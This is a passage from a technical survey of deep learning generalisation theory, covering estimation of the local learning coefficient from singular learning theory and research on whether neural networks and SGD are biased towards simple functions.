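2. Pick a random batch of examples and move the parameters w by (η/2)·[−(n/log n)·∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η in each parameter.
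3. Record the loss and repeat the move, usually thousands of times.
4. Discard the early part of the run, average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by n/log n.

The gradient in step 2 pulls w towards lower loss and the noise pushes it in random directions. The term γ(w* − w) is a restoring force that keeps w near the starting point. Each move costs about as much as a step of SGD. The result is

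λ̂(w*) = (n/log n)·(average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

An example with a single parameter, w, shows why this works. With 10,000 examples, n/log n is 1,086. If the excess loss is w², the sampler visits each value of w with probability proportional to e^(−1,086w²), ignoring the restoring force. The average of w² is then 1/(2 × 1,086), and multiplying by 1,086 gives 1/2, the correct λ. If the excess loss is w⁴, the sampler moves further from zero, but the average excess loss is only 1/(4 × 1,086), which gives λ = 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the estimate of λ.

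The step size η, the number of steps and the strength γ all need tuning. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run breaks down numerically. They recommend running the sampler until the recorded loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

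*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the choice of γ as a trade-off, because the sampler should cover the whole minimum without reaching neighbouring ones. If the restoring force is too weak, the sampler may find a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate too low or even negative. If the force is too strong, the estimate is also too low, because the sampler can't spread out. In the one-parameter example, γ = 100 lowers the result for w² only from 0.50 to 0.48, but for w⁴ from 0.25 to 0.10. The error is largest for the very flat directions that distinguish a singular model from a regular one.

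### Checks against known answers

Aoyagi's exact formula for linear networks can be used to test the estimator. Lau and colleagues generated 545 random linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. They sampled around the true parameters of each network, using 100,000 or a million training examples. The estimates followed the exact values over the whole range of sizes, and they also did so when the sampling started from parameters found by SGD.

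The estimator measures the local learning coefficient, but Aoyagi's formula gives the global one. Lau and colleagues assumed that the two differ little in linear networks. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers of this kind, uses a separate formula for typical solutions because their local coefficient can differ from the global one.

Outside linear networks, there are several gaps between the estimate and the theory. The definition of λ(w*) uses a ball with a sharp edge, while the sampler uses a gradual restoring force. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient for suitable γ. They are also unsure whether Watanabe's variance condition holds for real data. Watanabe's theorems assume analytic log-probabilities, but the output of a ReLU network has corners. Analyticity is sufficient but not necessary, so the formulas may still hold for ReLU networks,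 though the existing proofs don't cover them. In a small ReLU network, the estimator agreed with a slower, more exact sampler, which supports the sampling step but not the link to the true λ.

Lau and colleagues measured a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units that classified the ten MNIST digits. It had 1,863,690 parameters, and λ̂ was about 1,000. With 60,000 training images, λ/n would be about 0.017 nats, compared with 15.5 for a regular model of the same size. But the sampler took only 400 steps with γ = 100, whereas the runs on linear networks took at least 10,000 steps with γ = 1. Short runs and a strong restoring force both push the estimate down, and there is no exact value to compare it with. Lau and colleagues therefore rely mainly on comparisons between similar networks measured with the same settings.

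They made such comparisons for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate (the size of SGD's steps), the batch size and the momentum, with five runs for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave a lower λ̂ and better test accuracy, even though training loss was close to zero in most runs. The training settings changed both quantities, so the experiment can't show that a lower coefficient caused the better accuracy.

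A low coefficient also doesn't mean the function is simple. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-parameter model, w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 when the target is f₁ and 1/16 when it is f₂, so the model is biased towards the lookup table. They suspect that ordinary networks are different, because their parameters work more like a program's source code than like a parameter that mixes two fixed functions.

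### Stages in the training of small transformers

In Watanabe's theory, the posterior can jump from a simple region of parameters to a more accurate and more complex one as the number of examples grows. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar transitions during ordinary training. They estimated the local coefficient many times while training two small transformers, and treated each plateau in the curve of estimates as a boundary between stages.

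One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers, and its curve had five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. For example, if "the cat" has appeared earlier and "the" comes up again, the circuit predicts "cat". The circuit uses two kinds of attention head (a unit that looks up earlier positions in the text). Heads that find the previous token appeared in the third stage, and heads that use this information to copy the continuation appeared in the fourth.

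The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. It first learned the best prediction it could make without the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kind of problem it was trained on. Runs from different random starting points went through similar stages. In this transformer, standard measures of curvature showed no clear boundaries between the stages.

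These results are post hoc correlations. Hoogland and colleagues first located the plateaus, then searched for changes in behaviour and structure that coincided with them, and found such changes for most stages. They present this as preliminary evidence, and the version published in 2025 replaces the causal "Drives" in the title with "and".

Researchers also estimate the learning coefficient at points where it isn't defined. The definition applies only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, the volume V(ε) doesn't shrink to zero. Finding the right quantity for such points is an open problem. The estimator still returns a number at these points, and Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates with a strong enough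 restoring force.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them, which researchers call grokking. It is common when small networks learn modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one that fits the training data equally well. When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, which they propose is the generalising solution. The number of examples stays fixed during grokking, so the free energy can determine which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer but not when SGD will reach it.

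They derived formulas for a network with one hidden layer of K units that each square their input. They treat the hidden layer as frozen early in training, so only the output weights adapt to the training examples. For the generalising solution, they count the directions in which moving the whole network's parameters changes its function. The table shows the formulas' values for p = 53 and K = 1,024, the sizes in their main experiment.

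| Solution | Formula for λ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper limit | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all units distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 100 distinct units | 100(3p − 1)/2 | 7,900 |

With all units distinct, the generalising solution has the higher coefficient, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Its coefficient, 80,896, is only slightly below 81,408, which is half the parameter count, because the formula removes one redundant direction per hidden unit. The memorising values are lower partly because they exclude the weights of the frozen layer. The generalising solution is certain to have the lower coefficient only if its network has at most 35 distinct working units. Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a reference value and acknowledge that trained networks may have lower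 coefficients, but the formulas alone don't establish that generalising lowers λ.

The evidence that λ falls comes from measurements in 100 training runs. Accuracy on the training set rose almost at once. The estimated coefficient, λ̂, peaked and then fell as accuracy on new examples rose sharply, although the estimate used only training data. The average curvature of the loss followed a similar path until the network generalised, but then began to rise while λ̂ kept falling. The link between λ̂ and generalisation in these runs is again a correlation.

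Cullen and colleagues made one prediction from their formula, that the final coefficient should grow in proportion to K and almost in proportion to p. In their measurements, it grew linearly with both. However, the upper limit for memorising solutions is also proportional to p and to K, so this test can't distinguish between the two formulas.

### Larger language models

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, so estimates at that scale need a different check. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compression as the check. Suppose a sender transmits a data set by sending a model's parameters, then the data encoded with the model's probabilities. Sending more digits of each parameter shortens the encoded data but lengthens the description of the parameters. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code of this kind has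 an average length that exceeds the shortest possible by only λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term, the same penalty as in the free energy. The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that contains the true distribution. When λ is small, many nearby parameter settings are almost equally good, so a rough description of the parameters is enough.

This suggests that networks with a low coefficient should be easier to compress. Urdshals and colleagues took Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and compressed them until the loss rose by a fixed amount. One method stored each parameter in fewer bits, and another replaced the weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher estimated coefficients tended to be less compressible. For the method that used fewer bits, the relationship was linear over a large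 part of training.

The theory gave a reason to expect this direction, but the linear relationship is an observed correlation. Some of it may arise simply because both quantities change during training. The result supports using λ̂ to compare large models, but doesn't show that its absolute value is correct. According to Levine, research on jumps in the local coefficient is still mostly confined to fairly small networks, and its validation is preliminary. But Levine also reports that researchers have used related estimators to identify tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

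### Choosing data to steer the solution

Changing the training data and retraining is a stronger test than watching a curve. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the same kind of sampling to estimate an example's susceptibility, which is how the region around a solution would respond if that training example had slightly more weight. Susceptibility is minus the covariance, across the sampled parameter settings, between the model's overall excess loss and the amount by which its loss on that example exceeds its average loss. To estimate it for a single part of the network, they let only that part's parameters vary. They then choose a desired change in the solution and calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce it, a method they call patterning.

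In one experiment, Wang and Murfet used the 3-million-parameter language model from the work on stages. From its susceptibilities, they identified a group of tokens linked to the induction circuit, mostly ones that continue repeated text. They predicted that giving these tokens less weight in the loss would delay or prevent the circuit, and that more weight would speed it up. They then trained four models at each of the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4. At weight 0 the circuit hardly formed. At weights 2 and 4 it formed earlier than usual, and models at weight 4 often had three induction heads where ordinary ones had one or two. The prediction, made before the retraining, was correct. It was also fairly safe, since training puts little pressure on a network to build a circuit for tokens that don't count towards its loss.

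The other experiment tested the coefficient more directly. Transformers learned to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". Checking the nesting and counting the brackets then both fit the training data perfectly. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting scores close to 1, and one that counts scores close to 0. The average score over 100 networks was 0.310.

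If training favours solutions with lower coefficients, as a Bayesian posterior does, then data that raise the coefficient of the nesting solution should push networks towards counting. Based on the susceptibilities, Wang and Murfet chose to add strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so the strings don't directly rule out either rule. Measurements on 15 existing networks confirmed that the new data raised the coefficient for nesting and hardly changed it for counting. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks, and all learned to count, with an average score of 0.004.

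To produce the opposite shift, they added strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets, chosen to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. The average score rose to 0.497, as they predicted. But the coefficient fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting, so the relative advantage moved in the intended direction for a reason they hadn't foreseen. They suggest the change in the data was too large for the method, which assumes very small changes.

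### Beyond Bayesian learning

Watanabe's formula for generalisation error applies to a learner that averages over the posterior, but a trained network uses a single setting of its weights. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, point out that only experiments had supported the link between the local learning coefficient and the performance of such networks. They prove two results that don't depend on Bayesian averaging.

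The first concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. Its rank at a local minimum is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards, and Muta and Imaizumi prove that this rank is at most 2λ(w*). For the excess loss w₁² + w₂⁴, the rank is 1 and 2λ is 1.5. A low coefficient therefore guarantees a low rank. A low rank doesn't guarantee a low coefficient, because the second derivative at the minimum is zero both in directions where the loss rises like w⁴ and in directions where it doesn't rise at all.

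Their second result resembles the counting theorem for finite classes. Take all the loss functions that parameters near a best setting w₀ can produce, and ask how few of them are enough to come within a distance τ of every other one. Muta and Imaizumi show that this number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(w₀)),

where C and ρ are constants and τ must be greater than ρ. The number of parameters doesn't appear explicitly. For example, if λ(w₀) is 1,000 and C/(τ − ρ) is 9, the natural logarithm of the bound is about 4,600. In standard learning theory, a limit on this number also limits the gap between training error and true error.

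The theorem covers only a neighbourhood of a best parameter setting, so it applies to a trained network only if training ends there. It doesn't show that SGD tends to reach settings where λ is low. It also assumes that the model can match the best possible predictor and that the loss is analytic, and the second assumption again excludes ReLU networks.

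## Are untrained networks already biased towards simple functions?

A low learning coefficient doesn't guarantee that a network computes a simple function. Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their co-authors therefore study the functions directly, starting with the prior P(f), the probability that a network with random parameters computes f. This prior strongly favours simple functions in ordinary ReLU networks, but the bias is weaker or absent in some other networks.

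### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network that takes seven bits as input, has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and outputs one bit. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network can compute almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10¹⁰ random parameter settings and estimated P(f) by counting how often each function appeared.

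If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10¹⁰ draws would be less than one in a million trillion. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the frequencies covered as wide a range as a sample of that size can show. When ranked from most to least common, they closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function at rank r has probability

P = 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(88.7·r).

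On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the million most common functions have a combined probability of about 16%. The formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but the sample can show at most ten of those orders. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

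Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string, in a fixed order, and applying a Lempel–Ziv compression method, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string. A repetitive string such as 0101…01 has low complexity compared with a patternless one. In a sample of 10⁸ draws, all the functions with high probability had low complexity.

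They also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They drew 250 random parameter settings, each of which labels every image yes or no. Here they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, roughly the share of images that lie close to a boundary between the two labels. Labellings with a lower ratio had a higher estimated probability. They used this probability distribution as the prior in their PAC-Bayes bounds.

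### A bound from algorithmic information theory

The experiment was inspired by a general result that Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis published in 2018. It says that when random inputs go through a fixed, simple procedure, the probability of an output f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the procedure but not on f. For a network, the random inputs are the parameters and the output is the function.

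The bound follows from the fact that a probable function has a short description. Suppose a network with random parameters computes f with probability 1/1,024. A standard coding method gives each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so f's codeword is about 10 bits long. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the parameters can reconstruct the code and recover f from its codeword. The full description of f therefore takes about 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the network and the distribution. A function that needs a much longer description can't be this probable.

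The bound is an upper limit, so a simple function may still be rare. It also does not prove that a network has any bias. A network that gave every function of seven bits the same probability, 2^(−128), would satisfy the bound, because no such function needs much more than 128 bits to describe.

No algorithm can compute K(f), so experiments replace it with a measure such as Lempel–Ziv complexity. The proof also ignores constant terms, which matter little for very complex objects but could matter a great deal for a string of 128 bits. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, acknowledge that theorists don't fully understand why the bound works so well for small systems with these substitutes for K(f). They add that the bound may miss differences between architectures, because the architecture enters only through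 a and b.

### Why a perceptron prefers lopsided functions

Mingard and colleagues prove that a bias exists for one very simple network, the perceptron, which computes a weighted sum of its n input bits and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. Their version has no added constant, and its weights are drawn from a distribution in which changing the sign of any weight leaves the probability the same. Let t be the number of inputs, out of 2ⁿ, for which the perceptron outputs 1. They prove that every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n). t cannot be 2ⁿ because the all-zeros input always gives a sum of zero.

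The proof draws the weights in two steps, first their sizes and then their signs. All 2ⁿ combinations of signs are equally likely. Whatever the sizes are, each combination gives a different value of t, so all values of t are equally likely too. The table shows this for two inputs when the sizes are 2 and 1.

| Weights | Inputs that get "yes" | t |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| 2, −1 | 10, 11 | 2 |
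| −2, 1 | 01 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | none | 0 |

Each value of t has the same total probability, but some values correspond to many more functions than others, so each of those functions is less probable on average. With three inputs, a perceptron can compute 32 of the 256 possible functions.

| t | Number of functions | Average probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 7 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 or 6 | 3 | 1/24 |
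| 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 6 | 1/48 |

The constant function "always no" is therefore six times as probable as an average balanced function (t = 4). The gap grows quickly with n. A perceptron with seven inputs can compute 347,326,352 functions, so their average probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁹. "Always no" has a probability of 1/128, 2.7 million times the average.

Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function divides its inputs between yes and no. Functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer are also simple, because a short formula can list the exceptions. With seven inputs, a function with three exceptions needs fewer than 42 uses of "and" and "or". The perceptron has a 5.5% chance of computing a function with at most three exceptions, compared with about 2 × 10⁻³³ for a function picked uniformly from all 2¹²⁸.

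The theorem doesn't determine how probability is divided among functions with the same t. Of the six balanced functions of three bits, three copy one of the inputs and three follow more complicated rules. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, each of the six has probability 1/48. If the weights come from a normal distribution, each copying function has a probability of about 1/37 and each of the others about 1/68. In simulations with seven inputs and normally distributed weights, the most common balanced functions were also those that copy an input. The bias towards simple functions at a given t was weaker with uniform weights.

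Adding layers without a non-linear operation leaves the distribution of t unchanged, but adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias. Mingard and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks without added constants, each extra ReLU layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it the same. With very many layers, almost every random network gives one answer for all inputs, so the bias can become too strong to be useful.

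They found one exception. If the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without an added constant gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so it always answers yes to exactly half of all inputs. Adding a few ReLU layers restores the usual bias.

A preference for lopsided functions differs from a preference for simple ones, since a function with outputs 0101…01 is very simple but perfectly balanced. Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, found this difference in quantum neural networks, which are quantum circuits with adjustable settings. Their bias depends on how the circuit encodes the input. Pointing proved that one encoding has no bias at all. Two others favoured lopsided (low-entropy) functions but not simple ones, and networks using them generalised badly on functions that were simple but balanced. A fourth encoding did favour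 simple functions, but networks using it couldn't express parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is even.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

Even if networks have a simplicity bias, they may generalise for another reason. A direct test is to change the bias and see whether generalisation changes too. This is hard in ReLU networks, where the scale of the random weights makes almost no difference to the prior. Without added constants, doubling every weight in a ReLU network multiplies its output by a positive number, so its yes-or-no classifications stay the same.

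Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, solved this problem by using tanh units, whose output levels off when their input is large. They varied σ_w, which sets the typical size of the random starting weights. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, in which two different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. When σ_w is large, it is in a chaotic regime, in which small differences grow from layer to layer, so flipping one input bit can change the output unpredictably.

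Their network had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and σ_w ranged from 1 to 8. Even at σ_w = 8, the network had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2^(−128), so each of the simplest functions would still appear only about once in 3 × 10¹³ draws.

The larger number of complex functions counteracts this bias. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K, so if P(f) falls like 2^(−K), each level of complexity has about the same total probability. The network with σ_w = 1 came close to this. If P(f) falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the functions with K = 120 are together about a million times as probable as those with K = 20, although each one is far less probable. The network with σ_w = 8 likewise produced mostly complex functions.

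Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors. The function it found most often was usually simpler than the target, whereas the other network usually found functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

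In another experiment they trained on 100 inputs and rejected every solution whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. For a learner that picks at random among the remaining solutions, the error grew in proportion to the limit. The counting theorem's bound grows in the same way, because the logarithm of the number of allowed functions is roughly proportional to the limit. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference, because the network hardly ever found the more complex solutions. Wilson calls this kind of bias a soft inductive bias.

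Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were similar. Tanh networks with larger σ_w or more layers had higher test error. On MNIST images, random networks with larger σ_w also produced more complex labellings. However, these networks were too large for the full calculation possible with seven bits. Changing σ_w also changes how SGD moves through the parameters, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the prior from that of training.

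The journal's *Peer Review File* records disagreement about how much one can learn from such a small model. One referee called the seven-bit set-up "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can compute all 2¹²⁸ functions, so it can easily overfit, which is the problem they want to explain. They also got very similar results for infinitely wide networks. Another referee asked what the work added to existing theory about such networks. Mingard and colleagues answer in the published paper that existing theory shows how a network's bias must match the target for the network to generalise, but doesn't explain why the two match so often.

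### Which components create the bias

The tanh results show that not every network has a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which components produce it. They gave random weights to networks with two input numbers and evaluated each network on a grid of points, which turns its function into a greyscale picture. They then measured the picture's complexity by how rapidly it varies, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

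Almost all random ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, behaved similarly. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with larger weights or more layers. Making the network wider had no effect.

Other common components also affect complexity. Layer normalisation rescales the values in each layer to a standard spread, so the size of the weights no longer affects complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised complexity.

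Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up sine waves, and its parameters directly set each wave's strength and position. With random parameters, its pictures look like static. Gradient descent can train it, but they report that it is useless in practice because it doesn't generalise.

A bias towards simplicity can also prevent a network from generalising. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label changes as the sum increases. A ReLU network could fit the training data for all three divisors but generalised only with 10. Some networks with other types of unit learned all three versions once the experimenters tuned a factor that multiplies the input to each unit. Increasing this factor shifts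 the network towards more complex functions, and the versions with smaller divisors needed a larger factor.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best unit for each of more than 20 data sets. They described a unit's response by about 50 adjustable points, trained networks with it, and changed the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU and gained little accuracy. On 16 tabular data sets, such as records with dates and categories, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. The new units closed this gap by letting the networks learn more complex functions. In a table, a small change such as moving to the next day of the week can change the answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label.

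These results are compatible with those of Mingard and colleagues, who relied on the same sensitivity of tanh networks to the size of their weights. But the results rule out the claim that neural networks in general favour simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues suggest that ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they create a bias that suits common kinds of data. On that view, networks suit such data partly because researchers kept the designs that worked.

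### Transformers

In transformers, attention raises complexity and some other components lower it. To see the overall effect, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues gave random weights to GPT-2, an early language model, and had it produce 100 tokens from a single starting token. They averaged the results over 1,000 sets of weights. The sequences were fairly simple, as Goldblum and colleagues had found. Replacing the model's GELU activation functions with ReLU made the sequences simpler still, and replacing them with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex.

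Other work on transformers measures complexity by sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string of bits is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Earlier studies found that transformers struggle with functions whose average sensitivity is high, such as parity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of strings with sensitivity zero also matters. It considers transformers that must give the right answer for inputs of every length, with a score at least a fixed distance from the borderline. With probability one, a function that a random transformer computes in this way has many strings of sensitivity zero once the inputs are long enough, so functions with too few of these strings have prior probability zero.

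The table compares three functions. The middle columns give their values for strings of seven bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity zero | Finding for transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 | 0 of 128 | Prior probability zero on long inputs |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 0 of 128 | Prior probability zero on long inputs |
| Majority of the bits | 2.2 | 58 of 128 | Learned reliably in experiments |

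Copying the first bit is the simplest of the three by average sensitivity, yet the theorem excludes it along with parity. Copying is hard because attention spreads a fixed total weight over all positions, so if the parameters are bounded, the share of any one bit shrinks as the input gets longer. Layer normalisation can magnify a small difference only when the values it rescales are nearly equal.

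The theorem is hard to apply to real transformers because it describes what happens as the input length grows without limit. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the values, and engineers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with this constant can compute a function with a fixed margin at every length only if the function always gives the same answer. Yet real transformers do compute useful functions at ordinary lengths. The experiments are more directly relevant. Most strings had low sensitivity in random transformers, and this was still true after training.

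The preference for low sensitivity can prevent a transformer from learning the true function when its inputs are noisy. If some input bits are flipped at random, the function that best predicts from the noisy bits is often less sensitive than the true one. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tested transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depend on only a few bits. The transformers generally failed to recover the true function from noisy inputs, and did worse when the gap in sensitivity between the true function and the best predictor was larger. A learner without this bias could in principle have found the true function from the same data.

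### Which measure of complexity fits best?

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also fell as its shortest logical formula got longer and as two measures based on sensitivity increased. These measures agree on most functions but not all, and the researchers left open which one best captures the regularities of real data.

A one-line program can compute parity, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, yet parity is hard for standard networks to learn. Its complexity is high when measured by Lempel–Ziv compression or sensitivity. So if networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor, it isn't simply a bias towards functions with short programs.

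Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), proposes a measure that is easier to interpret, the length of a function's shortest DNF formula (conjunctions joined by "or"). Parity on seven bits needs 64 conjunctions of seven conditions each, because any conjunction that covers two strings with the answer yes also covers one with the answer no. Mingard proves that each network in a simplified model, where weights take only certain fixed values, corresponds to exactly one DNF formula. The shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weights that can compute it. In this model the prior falls exponentially with formula length, and functions that need long formulas aren't learnable. The exact correspondence holds only for the simplified network.

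The thesis also studies the prior without measuring complexity, by looking only at how quickly a function's probability falls with its rank. Mingard reports that Zipf's law holds for the priors of many architectures and data sets, and proves that learning efficiently requires a prior of this form. Some generalisation error always remains if probability falls more slowly than Zipf's law, and the learner fails to fit many targets if it falls faster. But the law doesn't determine which functions rank highest, so two networks that both follow it could favour different functions.

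A single complexity score has the same weakness. Teney, Jiang and colleagues found that on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with different units could have equal complexity but different accuracy. The units must therefore have biased the networks differently in some way that the score didn't measure.

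## Does training find functions as often as random sampling would?

A bias in random networks helps to explain generalisation only if trained networks share it. SGD starts from random parameters and moves downhill, and it could favour quite different functions from random sampling. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. The Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S), is the probability of f among random networks that fit S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a training run on S ends at f.

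Mingard and colleagues (2021, first released as a 2020 preprint) found that, in most of their experiments, SGD was about as likely to find a given function as random sampling was. They concluded that the architecture, not SGD, is the main source of the bias towards functions that generalise. Later studies that sampled the parameters of small networks directly found a larger role for SGD.

### A function as a hundred labels

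Nobody can list a network's answers to every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images. With two classes there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label them. An overparameterised network can produce any of these labellings and still fit its training set.

Their main experiment classified MNIST digits as even or odd. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They trained it on the same 10,000 images a million times, each time from new random parameters, and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. P_SGD(f|S) is the fraction of runs that produced the labelling f.

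Random networks almost never fit 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B(f|S) by treating the network as infinitely wide, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had done for P(S).

### The Gaussian process estimate

A network's output is a weighted sum over the units of its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and independent and the layer is very wide, the output for any one image follows a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. The outputs for several images follow a joint normal distribution. The architecture determines their correlations, which are strong for similar images. A random function whose outputs are jointly normal is called a Gaussian process, and the one that corresponds to an infinitely wide random network is called a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

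For one hidden layer of ReLU units without added constants, the correlation between the outputs for two images depends only on the angle θ between them as lists of numbers:

ρ = (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π.

Suppose the only training image has the target value +1, and outputs are scaled to have variance 1. Given that the training output is +1, the output for a new image has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two outputs. If the angle between the images is 20°, ρ is 0.94 and the new image gets a positive output with probability 99.8%. The probability is 78% at 60° and 63% at 90°.

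With many training images the same calculation uses matrices. The mean output for a new image is

kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where K holds the covariances between the training outputs, k holds those between the new output and the training outputs, and y is the list of targets, +1 or −1. The small number σ², here 0.002, allows the outputs to miss their targets slightly, as they do after training. A similar formula gives the covariances between the outputs for the test images. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of 100 test outputs from this distribution, turned positive outputs into one label and the rest into the other, and counted how often each labelling appeared.

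This works when training minimises squared error. Most classifiers instead minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. For these classifiers, Mingard and colleagues required only that the outputs have the correct signs, and the posterior then has no exact formula. They used expectation propagation, which approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. This gives estimates of P(f) and P(S), and P_B(f|S) is the first divided by the second.

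Expectation propagation tends to underestimate the probabilities. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying them all by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. The cross-entropy results are therefore better evidence of how the functions rank in probability than of the probabilities themselves.

### A few dozen functions out of 10³⁰

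In the MNIST experiment with squared error, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two estimates of each function's probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That difference is small here, because the average function that fits the training set has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a function that turns up once in a million draws is about 10²⁴ times as probable.

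The two samples had 913 functions in common. These made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

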